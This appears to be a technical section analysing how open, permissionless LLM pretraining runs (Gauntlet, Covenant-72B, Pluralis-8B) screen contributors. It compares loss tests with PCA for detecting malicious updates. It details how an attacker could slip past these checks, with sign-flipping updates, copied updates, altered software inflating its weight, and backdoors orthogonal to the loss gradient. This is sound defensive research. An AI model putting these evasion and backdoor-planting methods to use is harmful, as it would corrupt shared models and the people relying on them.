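The 0.1% figure was estimated from an attacker's costs, since nobody had counted compromised phones. The study also left out backdoors, which may need much smaller changes. The argument doesn't extend to open pretraining, where one malicious contributor among 20 makes up 5% of the group.

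### Gauntlet

Contributors to an open pretraining run supply computing power, while the training text is public. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a system that pays contributors in cryptocurrency according to how useful their updates are. It runs on a blockchain called Bittensor, and anyone can register. Computers called validators, whose owners deposit money that they can lose for dishonest or faulty work, score the contributors in each round:

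1. Contributors upload their compressed updates to cloud storage during a short window at the end of the round.
2. The validator runs quick checks on a large group of contributors.
3. It picks a small random sample of contributors, applies each one's update separately to a copy of the model, and measures how much the loss (prediction error) falls on random training text.
4. It repeats the measurement on the text it had assigned to that contributor for the round.
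5. It ranks the sampled contributors by their improvement on random text and adjusts their long-term ratings.
6. It combines the ratings with the results of steps 2 and 4 into a score, which determines each contributor's pay and whose updates enter the model.
7. It scales the selected updates to a common length before combining them.

The quick checks in step 2 look for late or missing updates and for data in the wrong format. They also test whether each contributor's copy of the model is up to date. The contributor sends two parameter values from every tensor (a block of parameters), and the validator compares them with its own.

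In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, every training step moved each parameter up or down by the same amount, so the validator could measure the average difference in steps, and it allowed up to three. A contributor reaches that limit after missing three steps if each parameter keeps moving the same way, or about 15 if the directions are random. Each failed check multiplies part of the contributor's score by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce that part to 24% of its original value.

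Step 4 is meant to catch contributors who copy someone else's update. Training on a text usually reduces the loss on that text more than on other text, so an honest update should have an advantage on its assigned text that a copied update lacks. The validator records +1 if the loss improved more on the assigned text than on other text and −1 if it improved less, and keeps a running average. Honest contributors should average above zero and copiers close to zero.

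Step 5 uses a long-term rating because the size of the improvement varies greatly from round to round, even for the same contributor. The validator therefore uses only the order of contributors within each sample to update their ratings with OpenSkill, a system designed for ranking players in multiplayer games.

Each contributor's payment is proportional to the square of the difference between their score and the lowest score. If two contributors are 1 and 3 points above the lowest, the second earns nine times as much as the first. This encourages people with ten processors to combine them into one good contribution instead of registering ten weak ones.

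### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet for 20,000 rounds. Its validators tested five contributors per round, and updates from the 15 highest-scoring contributors were added to the model with equal weight. On three standard tests, the finished model scored within half a percentage point of one trained conventionally for the same number of steps.

The controlled simulations included hard-working and careless contributors but no attackers. A contributor that processed twice as much text received a higher rating, and the rating of one whose model was three rounds out of date fell quickly.

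Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may miss some malicious behaviour, and that a contributor could do damage with one bad update, such as an enormous one, before its score falls. The published algorithm keeps only the sign of each number when it tests an update, so multiplying an update by a million wouldn't change its score, although they write that badly scaled updates will often receive poor loss scores. The protection against enormous updates comes from step 7, which in this run divided every update by its length. The researchers observed that this greatly reduced the effect of faulty or malicious contributors, but they don't say how many there were.

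Giving every update the same length doesn't stop a contributor from sending one that points in the wrong direction. The run also kept only the sign of each number in the combined update. Suppose the updates resembled those in the running example, with a true value of 0.1σ and noise of σ in each coordinate. Ignoring compression, about 65% of the signs would be right with 15 honest contributors. If two of the 15 instead sent 1σ in the wrong direction in every coordinate, only about 42% would be right, and the model would move backwards. The loss test should catch each attacker once the validator samples it, which takes five rounds on average with 25 contributors and five tested per round.

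### Covenant-72B

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used Gauntlet to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Contributors needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors each. Each contributor trained for 30 steps per round, then sent one in 64 of the values in its update, each rounded to two bits. Including the positions of those values, each update was about 2 GB.

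The server also scaled updates differently, relative to their median length. If five updates have lengths 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1,000, the median is 1.1, and the last update has to shrink by a factor of about 900. Unlike dividing every update by its own length, this keeps the typical size of the updates, which matters because the server averaged them without reducing them to signs.

At least 70 contributors took part over the run. On average, 24.4 submitted an update in each round, and 16.9 of those updates entered the model. A limit of 20 accepted updates per round explains some of the difference, and Gauntlet also rejected updates that failed its checks or seemed low in quality. Lidin and colleagues don't break the rejections down by cause, so the number of dishonest contributors can't be inferred from the difference.

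Any attempt to wreck the training failed. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B. It did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on some other tests, such as HellaSwag (80.6% versus 84.3%).

### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis Research mainly checks contributors before they join. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run in May and June 2026 that trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters. In total, 330 contributor machines took part, most with consumer graphics cards, and about 60 were active at a time.

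Pluralis divided the model into seven consecutive stages, and no contributor held all of them. Pluralis ran the first and last stages on its own machines. Each of the five middle stages ran on four Pluralis machines and about 12 contributor machines, each with its own copy of the stage. Every example passed through one machine per stage.

The machines in a stage trained on different examples, so their copies of the stage's parameters drifted apart. To limit this, they averaged 5% of the parameters every 20 steps, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps. Only Pluralis machines computed the averages, mainly because a contributor could disconnect before finishing.

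A service called the Authorizer can check four things before admitting a machine:

- It has enough memory and a fast enough connection.
- It runs an unmodified version of the training software.
- Other machines can reach it.
- Its owner has an authenticated identity, which Pluralis can ban.

Admitted machines receive a digital credential that expires, so Pluralis can also exclude a machine by refusing to renew its credential. The service rejected 99.98% of more than 3.3 million requests to join, but 89% of those rejections were because the run was full. Modified software was one of several causes that together accounted for less than 0.5% of rejections.

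During training, a machine shut itself down if it produced invalid numbers or failed in two of three averaging rounds. Pluralis also received alerts if the loss or gradients grew abnormally. Avraham and colleagues do not describe any test of whether a contributor's parameters would harm the model.

The check for unmodified software therefore has to prevent most deliberate attacks. This is difficult on a machine the attacker owns, because altered software may be able to imitate the original. The average weights each machine by its own count of the examples it processed, so altered software might inflate this count and gain too much weight.

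Splitting the model into stages also lets a malicious machine send false results to the stages before and after it, which then compute bad gradients. If one of the 16 machines in each middle stage is malicious and all machines receive equal work, about 28% of examples pass through at least one malicious machine, even though only 6% of the machines in those stages are malicious. Since all the honest copies of a stage receive a similar share of bad examples, their parameters may shift together, and comparing the copies with PCA would not reveal that shift.

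Avraham and colleagues also measured how much honest copies differed, using only Pluralis's own machines. The variance between copies grew in proportion to the time since they were last averaged. Independent random noise would produce this pattern, but PCA depends on how many directions the noise covers, which the measurement doesn't show. The typical difference between copies was slightly larger than the distance their average moved between snapshots 500 steps apart.

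In tests with deliberately disrupted connections, training could continue despite many failures. It slowed when fewer than about 85% of machines completed the averaging rounds, and recovered after the failing machines left. These tests covered crashes and delays, which are much easier to detect than a machine that stays connected and sends plausible but harmful values.

### No reported PCA and no reported attacks

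None of the three papers reports using PCA to detect malicious contributors, although it suits these runs better than it suits most private federations. The coordinator can read individual contributions, and all contributors train on similar public text, so an unusual update is less likely to come from unusual data. If the scaling in Covenant-72B gave all updates the same length, it also did the rescaling that PCA needs.

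In a private federation, a validator couldn't easily copy Gauntlet's loss tests. It would need text resembling each client's data, and it couldn't assign training examples because the federation exists to train on the clients' own data. A hospital with unusual patients might send an update that improves the model for those patients but increases the loss on the validator's data.

Contributors also have different motives. Gauntlet pays for useful updates, so it has to deal with people who want payment without doing the work, and who benefit from copying but not from ruining the model. But someone who wants to plant a backdoor may do all the work honestly and add a small change.

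None of the papers reports a confirmed attempt to sabotage a model or plant a backdoor. The good results make it unlikely that a crude attack on overall accuracy succeeded, but they provide almost no evidence about backdoors, because standard tests rarely reveal them. None of the papers describes a search for backdoors.

### Testing an update or comparing it with others

The loss test and PCA measure different things. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the validator's text, and suppose the validator subtracts β times the contributor's pseudo-gradient Δ (the update with its sign reversed) from the model's weights, where β is small. The loss then falls by about β times the inner product of g and Δ. The test therefore measures how far the contribution points along g, much like FLTrust's comparison with a trusted gradient. If the step is small, a change at right angles to g has almost no effect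 on the score.

A backdoor can be such a change, since random training text is unlikely to contain the attacker's trigger. A contributor could train honestly on its assigned text, add a backdoor and still receive a high rating. PCA can work without information about what the backdoor does, but only if several contributors share the change.

| Malicious contribution | Loss test | PCA on one round |
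|---|---|---|
| One contributor pushes against normal training | Detects it when sampled | Misses it if the update has normal length |
| Several contributors add the same backdoor | Misses it if ordinary text is unaffected | Detects it if the shared shift is large enough |
| One contributor adds a backdoor | Misses it if ordinary text is unaffected | Misses it if the update has normal length |

The Gram matrix exposes copied updates faster than Gauntlet's test on assigned text. In the running example, the cosine between two honest updates is about 0.01, while the cosine between an update and its copy is 1. The server would notice the pair immediately, though it would need upload times or the assigned-text test to tell who copied whom. The Gram matrix would also expose someone who registers twice, trains one update on both sets of assigned text and submits it under both names, even though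 that update could pass Gauntlet's test each time.

Comparing updates also takes much less computation than testing them. Suppose a validator tests 50 updates to the 7-billion-parameter model, using 100,000 tokens for each measurement. Running text through the model takes about one multiplication per parameter for each token, or 7 × 10¹⁴ per measurement. The validator measures the model once on random text before any update. It then takes three measurements per contributor, one on random text after the update and two on assigned text, before and after the update. These 151 measurements take about 10¹⁷ multiplications, 6,000 times as many as computing the exact Gram matrix.

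On a processor that performs 10¹⁵ multiplications per second, the loss tests would take under two minutes, or about 11 seconds if the validator tested only five contributors. The validator could also use a single gradient to approximate all the scores on random text, which would take about as much computation as three measurements instead of 51.

A coordinator that already runs loss tests could add principal component analysis (PCA) with little extra computation. For a 72-billion-parameter model with 20 contributors, PCA could, under ideal conditions, detect two colluders once the shift they both added to their updates reached about 0.3% of the length of a normal update. It is unknown whether a useful backdoor needs a shift that large.
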